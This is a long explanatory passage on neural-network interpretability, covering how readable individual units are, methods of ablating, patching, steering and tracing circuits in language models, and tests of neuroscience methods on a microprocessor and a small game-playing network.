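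Gao also describes a harsher test, in which Cammarata cut a layer of InceptionV1 from 480 units to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The ten units were readable but broad, and one combined what had been ten detectors for curves at different angles. This is weak evidence against superposition, the idea that networks pack unrelated features into the same units when they have too few units. Superposition doesn't clearly predict unrelated mixtures here, because this layer deals largely with curves and round shapes, which appear in almost every photograph, and in the experiment with 400 features, packing occurred only when features were rare. A better test would shrink a layer full of rare features.

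Units can specialise by themselves in simpler settings. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on artificial data from 25 clusters, each with its own rule for the right output, without telling the network which cluster an example came from. About 16% of the active ReLU units had weights aligned with a single cluster, and two-thirds of those had most of their activity on that cluster. With gated units like those in language models, 58% were aligned with a single cluster, and 72% of those had most of their activity on it. So about 10% of the active ReLU units and 40% of the active gated units met both criteria. This fits Cammarata's view that the design of a network affects how readable its units are, though real text doesn't come in 25 well-separated clusters.

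### Recursive generalization and the 90% estimate

Some units in language models still respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata explains most of these cases by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a unit's existing responses give rise to related new ones during training. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, but "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy", so the two look unrelated.

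One could easily make up a chain like this afterwards for almost any pair of things. Cammarata has better evidence, because he has watched units develop during training, and he says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. But even a true history may not help much with prediction. Someone who knew that a unit detected "iy" and "diy" would have little reason to expect "do it yourself" next rather than, say, the name of a hardware shop. The history helps explain the mixture, but it may not give us a short account of what else is in it.

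Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results in much larger models.

Cammarata acknowledges that these numbers are uncertain. They come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job, for example whether the same idiom in two languages is one or two. They also depend on how far down the list of activations the auditor goes. One unit's strongest activations are about the *Titanic*, while weaker ones include other voyages and steam engines. An automated audit found further, apparently unrelated jobs for this unit, but often it was detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. The tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. In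 the smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations.

The 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, because the 2023 project and the 2026 audits used different models and different standards, and the audits counted poles instead of whole units. Some of the improvement is probably real, since the models that write and check labels are far better than in 2023, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

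### The replies

The essay drew a lot of attention. One researcher called it a major moment in scientific history, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article from 19 October 2026. Goodfire also had money at stake. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had been discussing acquiring the company or partnering with it.

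Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which studies the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said that how much combinations of units matter was still an open question.

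Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. Cammarata's figure is an estimate of the share of poles that have a main function someone can name. A person could know the function of every part in a car engine and still be unable to say why the engine stalls on cold mornings. If "understanding the inner workings" means predicting what the units do together, both figures could be about right.

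In November, Goodfire published a technical companion to the essay that answered Potts's complaint about a hunch more directly. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Many of the model's units belong to groups called experts, and a small router chooses a few of these groups for each token.

Tigges and colleagues first checked whether the strong activations, which are the easiest to label, are also the ones that matter. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They then grouped each unit's strong activations by which earlier units caused them and which later units used them. Most units had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. They acknowledge that some units are genuinely polysemantic. Cammarata is one of the five authors,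 so the paper adds evidence for his essay but isn't an independent check on it.

Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each unit they studied, and Tigges and colleagues scored the descriptions in several ways:

- *Detection.* A judge model read the description and predicted whether the unit would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- *Simulation.* The judge predicted the activation token by token. Removing a unit damages the model's predictions, and putting the simulated activations in its place undid 73% of the damage, measured against the most that such a replacement could restore. This applies to strong activations only.
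- *Writing inputs.* From the description, a model wrote text that excited the units more than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Simulation is the most demanding of these. Detection is easier because random text is easy to tell apart from the passages that activate a unit most. The label "Colorado" would probably do well at detection even for a unit that responds only to Colorado's sports teams. A wrong label can also do well when the test is to write inputs that activate the unit. "Both inputs are on" is wrong about h2, but anyone who followed it and set both inputs to 2 would get an activation of 3, well above anything in the normal range.

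The 2.9% rise in loss may also reflect a larger drop in ability than it appears to. Bushnaq pointed out in 2024 that, in general, the same rise in loss is much worse for a model whose loss is already low, because the last small improvements take so much training.

### More units as models grow

Tigges and colleagues took their figure for silenced activations from one model. To see whether it was typical, inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters (*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, 2026) by keeping the strongest activations for each token, setting the rest to zero, and measuring how many units each model needed to keep its loss from rising more than 2.9%.

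In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many units, so the number needed rose. The same happened in all four families of dense models, which are models without experts:

| Model family | Parameters | Units needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
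| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

This doesn't refute the 90% estimate, because each of 286,000 units could have a clear label. But it makes the labels less useful for understanding the network. If a full account of how the largest Gemma 3 model processes a single token has to mention 286,000 units, it will be long even if every label is clear. For larger models, the list includes more units but a smaller share of the total.

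The Qwen model that Goodfire tested also looks less sparse when all its active units are counted. Tigges and colleagues left unchanged one expert that is active for every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert's units, the model was keeping about 18% of its active units, compared with about 7.8% of the active units in the chosen experts alone. Ranking all the units together reduced the share needed to 12%.

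The router may also make units look more selective than they are. If it sends only certain kinds of token to an expert, the units inside will seem selective because they process no others. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the units looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from the sorting. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

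Answering a narrow question about a network may require far fewer units than explaining the whole network. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues studied circuits, the subsets of a network's parts that carry out particular tasks. They found that circuits made of single units are as sparse as those made of sparse autoencoder features. If so, the case for training a sparse autoencoder before looking for circuits is weaker than it seemed in 2023.

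### Learned features that turn out to be units

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) helps to explain why units do so well. It examines 13 transcoders for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder learns a list of sparse features, but it uses them to imitate what a layer does to its input instead of rebuilding the layer's activations.

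Each transcoder feature has a set of input weights and a set of output weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared both sets with those of every unit in the original layer. Some features closely matched a single unit in both sets, so the transcoder had in effect learned a copy of that unit. These copies were a minority of the features but were active much more often than the others. In late layers they accounted for over half of all feature activations, and for 83% in the largest Gemma model tested. They were rare in early layers.

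The features that weren't copies varied more when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start, and they corresponded poorly to how the original layer responds to small changes in its input. If training twice on the same network produces different features, at least some of them probably reflect the method more than the network.

But in a test of whether a judge could recognise what a unit or feature responds to, units roughly matched transcoder features only at the strongest activations and did clearly worse over the full range. Transcoder features were also much better at picking out very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases, and for each one picked the feature and the unit that best signalled its presence. The text that most strongly activated the chosen feature contained the phrase 76% of the time, compared with close to zero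 for the chosen unit.

This evidence gives some support to both sides of the dispute. Many units in late layers are meaningful enough that a method designed to replace them repeatedly recovers them. But under the superposition hypothesis, a network should spread rare and specific things over several units, and the phrases seem to be spread this way.

### What a label leaves out

Most labels describe what makes a unit active but not what the unit then does. In a language model, each unit adds a fixed pattern, multiplied by its activation, to a running total that later layers take as input.

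*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model made by Meta, that is active in a passage about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in another about the author of the Gospel of John. In both passages, the unit pushes the model towards the word "John". The unit looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs, and its automated label, which describes only when it is active, doesn't mention John. Across the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

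A label based on inputs can make a simple unit look complicated, and it can make different units look the same. Suppose two units are both active for text about Colorado, but one strengthens the model's record that the subject is Colorado while the other erases it. They would get the same label and pass the same detection test. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) instead classifies units by how their outputs relate to their inputs, and finds that many manipulate the same information that activates them.

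Even a label that covers both sides doesn't show how much the unit matters. Shone and Dunlap found that the units involved in recalling a fact generally represent concepts related to it, but that you usually have to change many of them before the model gets the fact wrong. Even if a unit has an accurate label and pushes towards the right word, the model might give the same answer without it.

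## Intervention: removing, swapping and amplifying parts

Suppose we add a third middle unit to the counting network, h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), and connect it to the output with a weight of zero. For every input, h3 has the same activation as h2, so any label that fits one fits the other, and both correlate equally well with the output. But removing h2 breaks the network, while removing h3 changes nothing. Recording activations would not reveal this difference, because recordings only show which activations occur together. To find out which ones affect the output, we have to change them.

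In a network this small, we could look up the zero weight instead. But a unit in a large network can affect the output along millions of paths through later layers, so no single weight gives its total effect.

Scientists studying causes usually have to first work out which variables affect which. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect* that anyone with access to a network can skip this step, because the program is itself the causal diagram.

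### Three ways to intervene

Let y(x) be the output for input x, and let y(x | do(h = c)) be the output when we hold one activation h at the value c and let the rest of the network run as usual. An ablation holds h at a value that carries no information about the current input, and measures

effect = y(x | do(h = c)) − y(x).

In zero ablation, c is 0. In mean ablation, c is the unit's average activation over many inputs. Resample ablation uses the activation from another input picked at random. The choice matters even in the counting network, where the average activation of h2 over the four cases is 0.25:

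| x1 | x2 | Intact output | h2 held at 0 | h2 held at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |

Zero ablation makes the network wrong in one case and mean ablation makes it wrong in all four, though both remove the same unit.

Activation patching takes the new value from a second input, x′, which the researcher chooses to differ from x in some informative way:

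effect = y(x | do(h = h(x′))) − y(x).

In the run on (1,1), h2 is 1. If we copy that value into the run on (1,0), h1 stays at 1 and the output is 1 − 2 × 1 = −1. The intact network never produces −1 from inputs between 0 and 1. No input of any size makes h1 and h2 both equal 1, because h2 is 1 only when the inputs total 2, and then h1 is 2. The patch correctly shows that h2 lowers the output, but it puts the network into a state it could never reach by itself. If we also copy h1, the network is in a state it can reach, and the output is 0, the right answer for (1,1).

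Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose a scale for how far an intervention pushes a part. For a pair of inputs, let m be the midpoint between the part's two activations and let Δ be h(x′) − h(x). Holding the part at the value v is then a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of +1 leaves the part as it was, −1 gives it the value from the other input, and a dose below −1 pushes it past that value. For h2 on (1,1), with (1,0) as the other input, m is 0.5 and Δ is −1, so zero ablation is a dose of −1, or a complete swap. If we start from (1,0) instead, Δ is 1 and zero ablation is a dose of +1, which changes nothing. Researchers who average an ablation's effect over many inputs are therefore averaging over very different doses.

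Steering adds a chosen pattern to a whole layer's activations:

h → h + αv,

where h is now the list of activations in the layer, v is the pattern and α is the strength. A negative α suppresses the pattern. Nothing in the formula limits α, so it is easy to steer a network far outside its normal range.

### Tracing the steps to a word

A large language model has far too many parts for researchers to change each one in turn, so they need a hypothesis about which to change. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) generate hypotheses with attribution graphs, diagrams of how features influence one another as the model produces a particular output. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model that Anthropic released in 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in detail.

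Language models alternate layers of units, which process each token separately, with attention layers, which move information from one token's position to another. The method has five steps:

1. *Train a replacement.* A kind of transcoder learns features that imitate the layers of units. Each feature takes its input from one layer and contributes to the imitation of that layer and all later ones. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Putting these features in place of the units gives the replacement model.
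2. *Correct it for one prompt.* The replacement makes mistakes, so the researchers add error terms that fill the gaps. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which set how much information moves between which tokens, and hold them fixed.
3. *Calculate the connections.* The influence of feature s on feature t is A = a × w, where a is the activation of s and w is the total weight of the paths from s to t. Adding up the influences on a feature gives its input. In the counting network on (1,1), the influence of h1 on the output is 2 × 1 = 2, that of h2 is 1 × (−2) = −2, and the total is 0.
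4. *Prune and group.* A program removes the features and connections that matter least. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain, so people group similar features by hand.
5. *Intervene on the original model.* The researchers suppress or add features and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

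The last step is essential because the corrections guarantee that the replacement matches the original. Without them the match is much looser. In a small 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had limited these to prompts where the original predicted the right token but didn't give it a very high probability. Even a perfect match in outputs wouldn't show that the two models compute them in the same way, as the counting and comparing networks demonstrate.

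One case is a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "a starving rabbit". In the graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line, and they influenced the choice of "rabbit" several words later. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise, settling on a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. They now hypothesized that it plans, in the limited sense that it represents the last word in advance and this representation affects the words leading up to it.

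When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". They also suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green", taken from another poem. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. That is good evidence for planning, because if the feature simply made "green" more likely, adding it later in the line should also have worked. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

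The injections show what the model does once it has planned a word, but not how often it plans one. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they looked at. Either the transcoder failed to capture planned-word features in the other poems, or the model doesn't always plan.

Another case is the sum 36 + 59. In the graph, one path estimates that the answer is near 92, while another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1, and not the two paths in the graph.

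The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in unexpected places, such as academic citations. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and you can work out the year by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, the model's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected from the features' roles in simple sums.

These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The graphs leave out whatever the pruning removes and whatever is in the error terms, which nobody can interpret. They also don't show why attention moves information where it does, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. For example, when the model gives the opposite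 of "small", the features for "opposite" seem to work mainly by changing the attention patterns, so the graph misses the most important link.

Some interventions also used unnaturally large changes. To make the model give a synonym instead of an opposite, the researchers had to add the synonym features at six times their usual strength. This shows that the features can affect the answer, but is weaker evidence about what they do at normal strength. Whether a traced circuit is the only one that fits the evidence is a separate, mathematical problem.

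### Swapping one concept for another

A graph covers one prompt and takes a lot of work to read. In a later Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) look for coarser patterns that they can find automatically. For each token in a model's vocabulary, they calculate the pattern of activations that most raises the model's tendency to produce that token, either immediately or later in the text. They average this over a thousand prompts so that the pattern reflects a general tendency rather than the context of one sentence.

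Their main intervention exchanges two of these patterns. If V is a table with the patterns for two words as its columns, the amounts of each word in the activations h are c = V†h, where V† is the pseudoinverse of V (a standard way to solve for such amounts). The new activations are

h + V(σ(c) − c),

where σ exchanges the two amounts. If h contains 3 of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the new activations contain 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and everything unrelated to the two patterns stays the same.

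Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally answers "8" when it completes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but its pattern is present in the model's middle layers. When researchers swapped the "spider" pattern for the "ant" pattern, the model answered "6". On 50 questions that needed an unstated middle step like this, a similar swap made the matching new answer the model's first choice 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

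Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the animal, which is the middle step, took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the number. This suggests that the model uses the animal to find the number. If the pattern for "spider" simply contained some of the pattern for "8", both swaps should work at the same depth.

The researchers also compared these word patterns with the rest of what a model represents about a concept. For 90 questions, they built a fuller representation of the middle step by averaging activations over prompts that implied it in different ways. The word patterns accounted for only about 10–15% of the variation in this representation, but they affected the answer more than the rest did. Swapping them changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping everything else changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also stopped the change from spreading back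 into the word patterns.

The name "workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once. If these patterns work that way, a single swap should change the answers to many different questions. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with 16 kinds of question, such as a country's capital or its main language. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, perhaps because the model handles small numbers in some other way. These results partly support the workspace claim. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have experiences. Two neuroscientists from outside Anthropic, Dehaene and Naccache, questioned the work before publication. They report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026)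 that the paper changed partly in response.

One experiment shows why reading a representation isn't enough. Researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 several tasks involving passages in languages such as Spanish, without naming the language. The pattern for "Spanish" was present about equally often in all the tasks. Swapping it for the pattern for "French" changed the model's answer when it was asked to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. For the author, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But the swap didn't stop the model from continuing the passage in Spanish, or from detecting a French sentence that interrupted it. A researcher who only read the activations would have concluded that the pattern mattered equally in every task.

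### When removing a part seems to do nothing

The model used some information about the language when it continued in Spanish, so that information must also exist outside the pattern that the researchers swapped. An intervention without an effect shows only that the network didn't need that part in that state to produce the same output. The part may still have contributed before the intervention.

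In a small example network, unit a copies a positive input u, unit b computes ReLU(u − a), and the output is a + b. Normally a equals u, so b is zero and the output comes entirely from a. If we remove a, b becomes u and the output stays the same. Removing only b doesn't change the output either. Testing the units one at a time therefore suggests that neither matters, but removing both reduces the output to zero.

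Something similar happens in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model predicts "Mary". Three attention heads, which are separate parts of the attention layers, help bring that name to the end of the sentence. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" as the difference between their logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities. The difference is normally 2.57. Removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28, or about 11%, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

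Compensation is common, though its size varies. McGrath and colleagues removed whole attention layers from a model with 7 billion parameters while it was recalling facts. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads while several models processed ordinary text, and measured

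self-repair = change in the output − change in the head's direct contribution.

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right word's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in many heads, mostly in later layers. It was partial on average and varied greatly from token to token. Removing a head sometimes improved the model's prediction.

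Part of this self-repair comes from rescaling rather than backups. Before a language model produces its logits, it rescales its activations to a standard size. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for 30% of self-repair. More recently, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports 0.97 logits of repair after ten heads were removed from the larger GPT-2 XL, and attributes 0.51 of that to changes in other components.

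Ahmad and colleagues think that many apparent backups are counterweights, parts that were already counteracting the removed one. Suppose that a head adds 0.5 to a logit and a later unit responds by subtracting 0.3. Removing the head takes away both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.2. The numbers are the same as in the self-repair example, but here the later unit has only stopped subtracting, and nothing has taken over the head's function.

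A single ablation can't distinguish a counterweight from a backup that switches on, but a series of doses can. A backup should do nothing until the signal falls below some level, while a counterweight should respond linearly to the dose. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 units and patterns in four language models that were judging whether statements were true. Of these, 68 responded linearly, with 52 acting as counterweights and 16 passing the signal on. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the response to doses in between fairly well. In GPT-2 small's circuit for names, seven of the ten heads they could test also responded linearly, all as counterweights.

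The strength of a counterweight correlated with how closely its input weights matched the output of the part it opposed, so researchers could partly predict the compensation before removing anything. This is some of the better evidence that access to the weights can help with prediction. However, the response to dose is linear only between +1 and −1, and the researchers chose the 81 parts because their weights favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsehood, so other kinds of part may behave differently.

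Testing parts one at a time isn't enough, and testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues avoid most of this work by removing a known group first and then testing which remaining heads have become more important. Their test scored a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. But the test needs a known group to start from. When they started by removing other groups of three heads, which did similar damage, the test no longer found the backups.

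### Networks trained to have few connections

All of these methods start with a network trained only to perform well. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead tried to make the network simpler during training. They trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Having so few connections per unit makes it hard to spread a computation over many units.

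They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with every other part fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, which suggests that the rest of the model could not do the circuit's job.

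The circuit for closing a quotation has 12 parts and 9 connections. Python allows single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark must match the opening one. One unit detects quotation marks of either kind. A second unit is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model produces. Someone could write this algorithm by hand after reading the description.

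Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the tokens so far, and outputs two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the detector gives 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else. Two opening brackets in 8 tokens give an average of 0.25, but two in 16 tokens give 0.125, the same as one in 8. The model should therefore fail on long nested lists. It should also add an extra closing bracket when a comment before the list contains an unmatched opening bracket. Both predictions were correct. Even dense models of similar ability made mistakes on the long lists. Researchers thus used a short account of one circuit to predict what the whole network would do on new inputs, which is what understanding requires.

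The method worked on a small scale. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day studying each by hand. The circuits' parts are also used for other tasks. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which this task uses 9. For the bracket circuit the total is at least 283, and the researchers doubt that they could have traced it without knowing the task in advance. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights and finds that a substantial share of the nonzero ones are interpretable, far more than in dense models.

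A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes it easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. They also acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case no method of training or tracing would produce one.

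Since people will go on using dense models, Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside the dense one, with additional layers that translate activations between the two. They then changed the sparse model's representation of which quotation mark had opened a string, and translated that change into the dense model's activations. This made the dense model much more likely to close the string with the other mark. The same procedure had a weaker effect on a second task, deciding whether a line of code should end in a colon.

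## Tests of the methods on systems whose workings are known

Researchers have no complete and correct account of how a large language model works, or ground truth, to check a circuit diagram against. They can instead test their methods on a system whose workings are already known. They analyse it as if it were unfamiliar, then compare their findings with the ground truth.

For example, we can immediately reject the mistaken "ignore the sign" account of the counting network because we chose the weights. In an unfamiliar network, the same mistake would probably go unchallenged. Tests like this are better for ruling out bad methods than for confirming good ones, since a method that works on a small, tidy system may still fail on a large one.

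### A chip that runs Donkey Kong

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a computer chip, the MOS 6502. It was the processor of the Apple I, and a nearly identical version ran Atari's early games console. A team called Visual6502 had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) connect. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run real games. Jonas and Kording could read or change the state of every transistor in it, the same access that researchers have to an artificial network.

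Engineers understand this chip at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. The part that does arithmetic contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. A good method should get at least part of the way to this description.

Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, with nobody playing, and treated the games as if they were three behaviours of an animal. They first applied an algorithm for finding cell types in brain tissue, which sorted some of the transistors into groups by their connections. The groups made some sense. One contained transistors that store a value, and another controlled the transfer of data between registers and the rest of the chip. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor,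 and the groups gave little idea of how the chip computes.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" next tested lesions by forcing each transistor in turn to stay on and checking whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were each necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. Each transistor does a small general job, such as one step of an addition, that any program can use. A neuroscientist with these data might wrongly conclude that some of the 186 are Donkey Kong transistors. The lesions show only which jobs one game needed while starting up and the others didn't, and the pattern probably wouldn't carry over to a fourth game.

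Jonas and Kording measured tuning by counting how often each transistor switched on and comparing this with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to a particular brightness, much like neurons in the visual system. None of the five they show has a direct role in setting a pixel's brightness. The tuning probably arose because different stages of a game use both different transistors and different colours.

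Correlations between transistors were no more helpful. In a sample of 64, most pairs were almost uncorrelated, yet treating the transistors as independent gave very wrong predictions for the group. Neuroscientists have found the same pattern in living tissue and often hope to learn from it how neurons interact, but the very simple interactions on the chip produce similar statistics.

Other analyses came closer to describing how the chip works but still explained little. Averaging the activity over regions of the chip produced brain-like rhythms, which are by-products of the computation. A test of whether one region's past activity helps predict another's found some real influences and missed others. When Jonas and Kording condensed the activity of all the transistors into six time courses, two matched the chip's clock signals and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing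 memory. Those signals are important, but identifying them doesn't explain how the chip runs a program.

Jonas and Kording agree that brains differ from chips, since neurons are noisier and more complex than transistors, have far more inputs and work in parallel on a much larger scale. But they argue that most of these differences should make the chip easier to analyse, and they see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains.

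A more important difference for artificial networks is that a processor is a general-purpose machine whose behaviour depends on the program in memory, so nothing makes its transistors specialise in Donkey Kong. A trained network stores what it has learned in its weights, and its units can specialise. Some units in InceptionV1, for example, detect curves. So although tuning curves failed on the chip, they won't necessarily fail on networks.

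The experiment also tested the methods under unfavorable conditions. Jonas and Kording say that lesions would have revealed more if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip ran, and that anyone who knew to expect adders could have searched for them. People who study artificial networks can choose their inputs freely and can often guess what to look for.

Jonas and Kording had complete wiring, complete recordings and complete control, but a broad set of respected methods still left them well short of an explanation that engineering students learn in a term or two. Their study shows that such access isn't enough by itself, though it doesn't show that networks are beyond understanding.

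### Networks as the test system

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed a fairer test that uses artificial networks instead of chips. These networks have more in common with brains than chips do, because their units take weighted sums of many inputs and work in parallel, and the networks acquire their abilities through learning. Lindsay suggested applying a neuroscientific method to a network, turning the result into a hypothesis about how the network works, and then doing the experiment that would best test it. That experiment is often impossible in a brain but usually easy in a network. Since every unit in a network can be recorded, a failed hypothesis can't be blamed on missing recordings.

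Nobody knows in advance what algorithm a trained network uses, and Lindsay considers this an advantage for testing methods. Researchers who know the answer may steer towards it without noticing, and test systems with tidy mechanisms favour methods that look for them. Tests with a known answer are also useful, because without one a wrong explanation can pass a badly chosen experiment.

Researchers had already done some of this testing. Lindsay cites several studies in which units with sharp preferences mattered much less to a network's performance than neuroscientists' interest in such neurons would suggest. A 2019 study found that representational similarity analysis, a tool that Doerig and colleagues recommend, partly reflects features of a network that are unrelated to its function.

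Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, tested lesioning. They used an evolutionary algorithm to evolve a network of only 19 units to play Space Invaders. It plays badly, with an average score of 337, compared with 1,652 for people and 148 for random moves. But it is small enough that they could trace what happened after each lesion.

The first test was to remove one part at a time. Removing unit 0 made almost no difference. Cutting unit 0's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection, even though removing the unit removes that connection too.

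Unit 0 stands for the action "do nothing". One of the input units excites it, and its negative connection to itself inhibits it. Without the self-connection, the player does nothing too often and gets shot. Removing the whole unit does no harm because the player can then no longer choose to do nothing. Cutting both the self-connection and the excitatory input also restores the score. Similarly, neurologists have observed in cats and people that a second brain injury can partly reverse the effects of a first.

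To detect such effects, Fakhar and Hilgetag calculated Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. The Shapley value of a part is

average of (score with the part − score without it),

taken over random orders of removing all the parts, so that the others are sometimes present and sometimes not. A simplified version of their case has two connections and a score of 1 if the player moves and 0 if it freezes:

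| Exciting input | Self-connection | Score |
|---|---|---|
| present | present | 1 |
| present | cut | 0 |
| cut | present | 1 |
| cut | cut | 1 |

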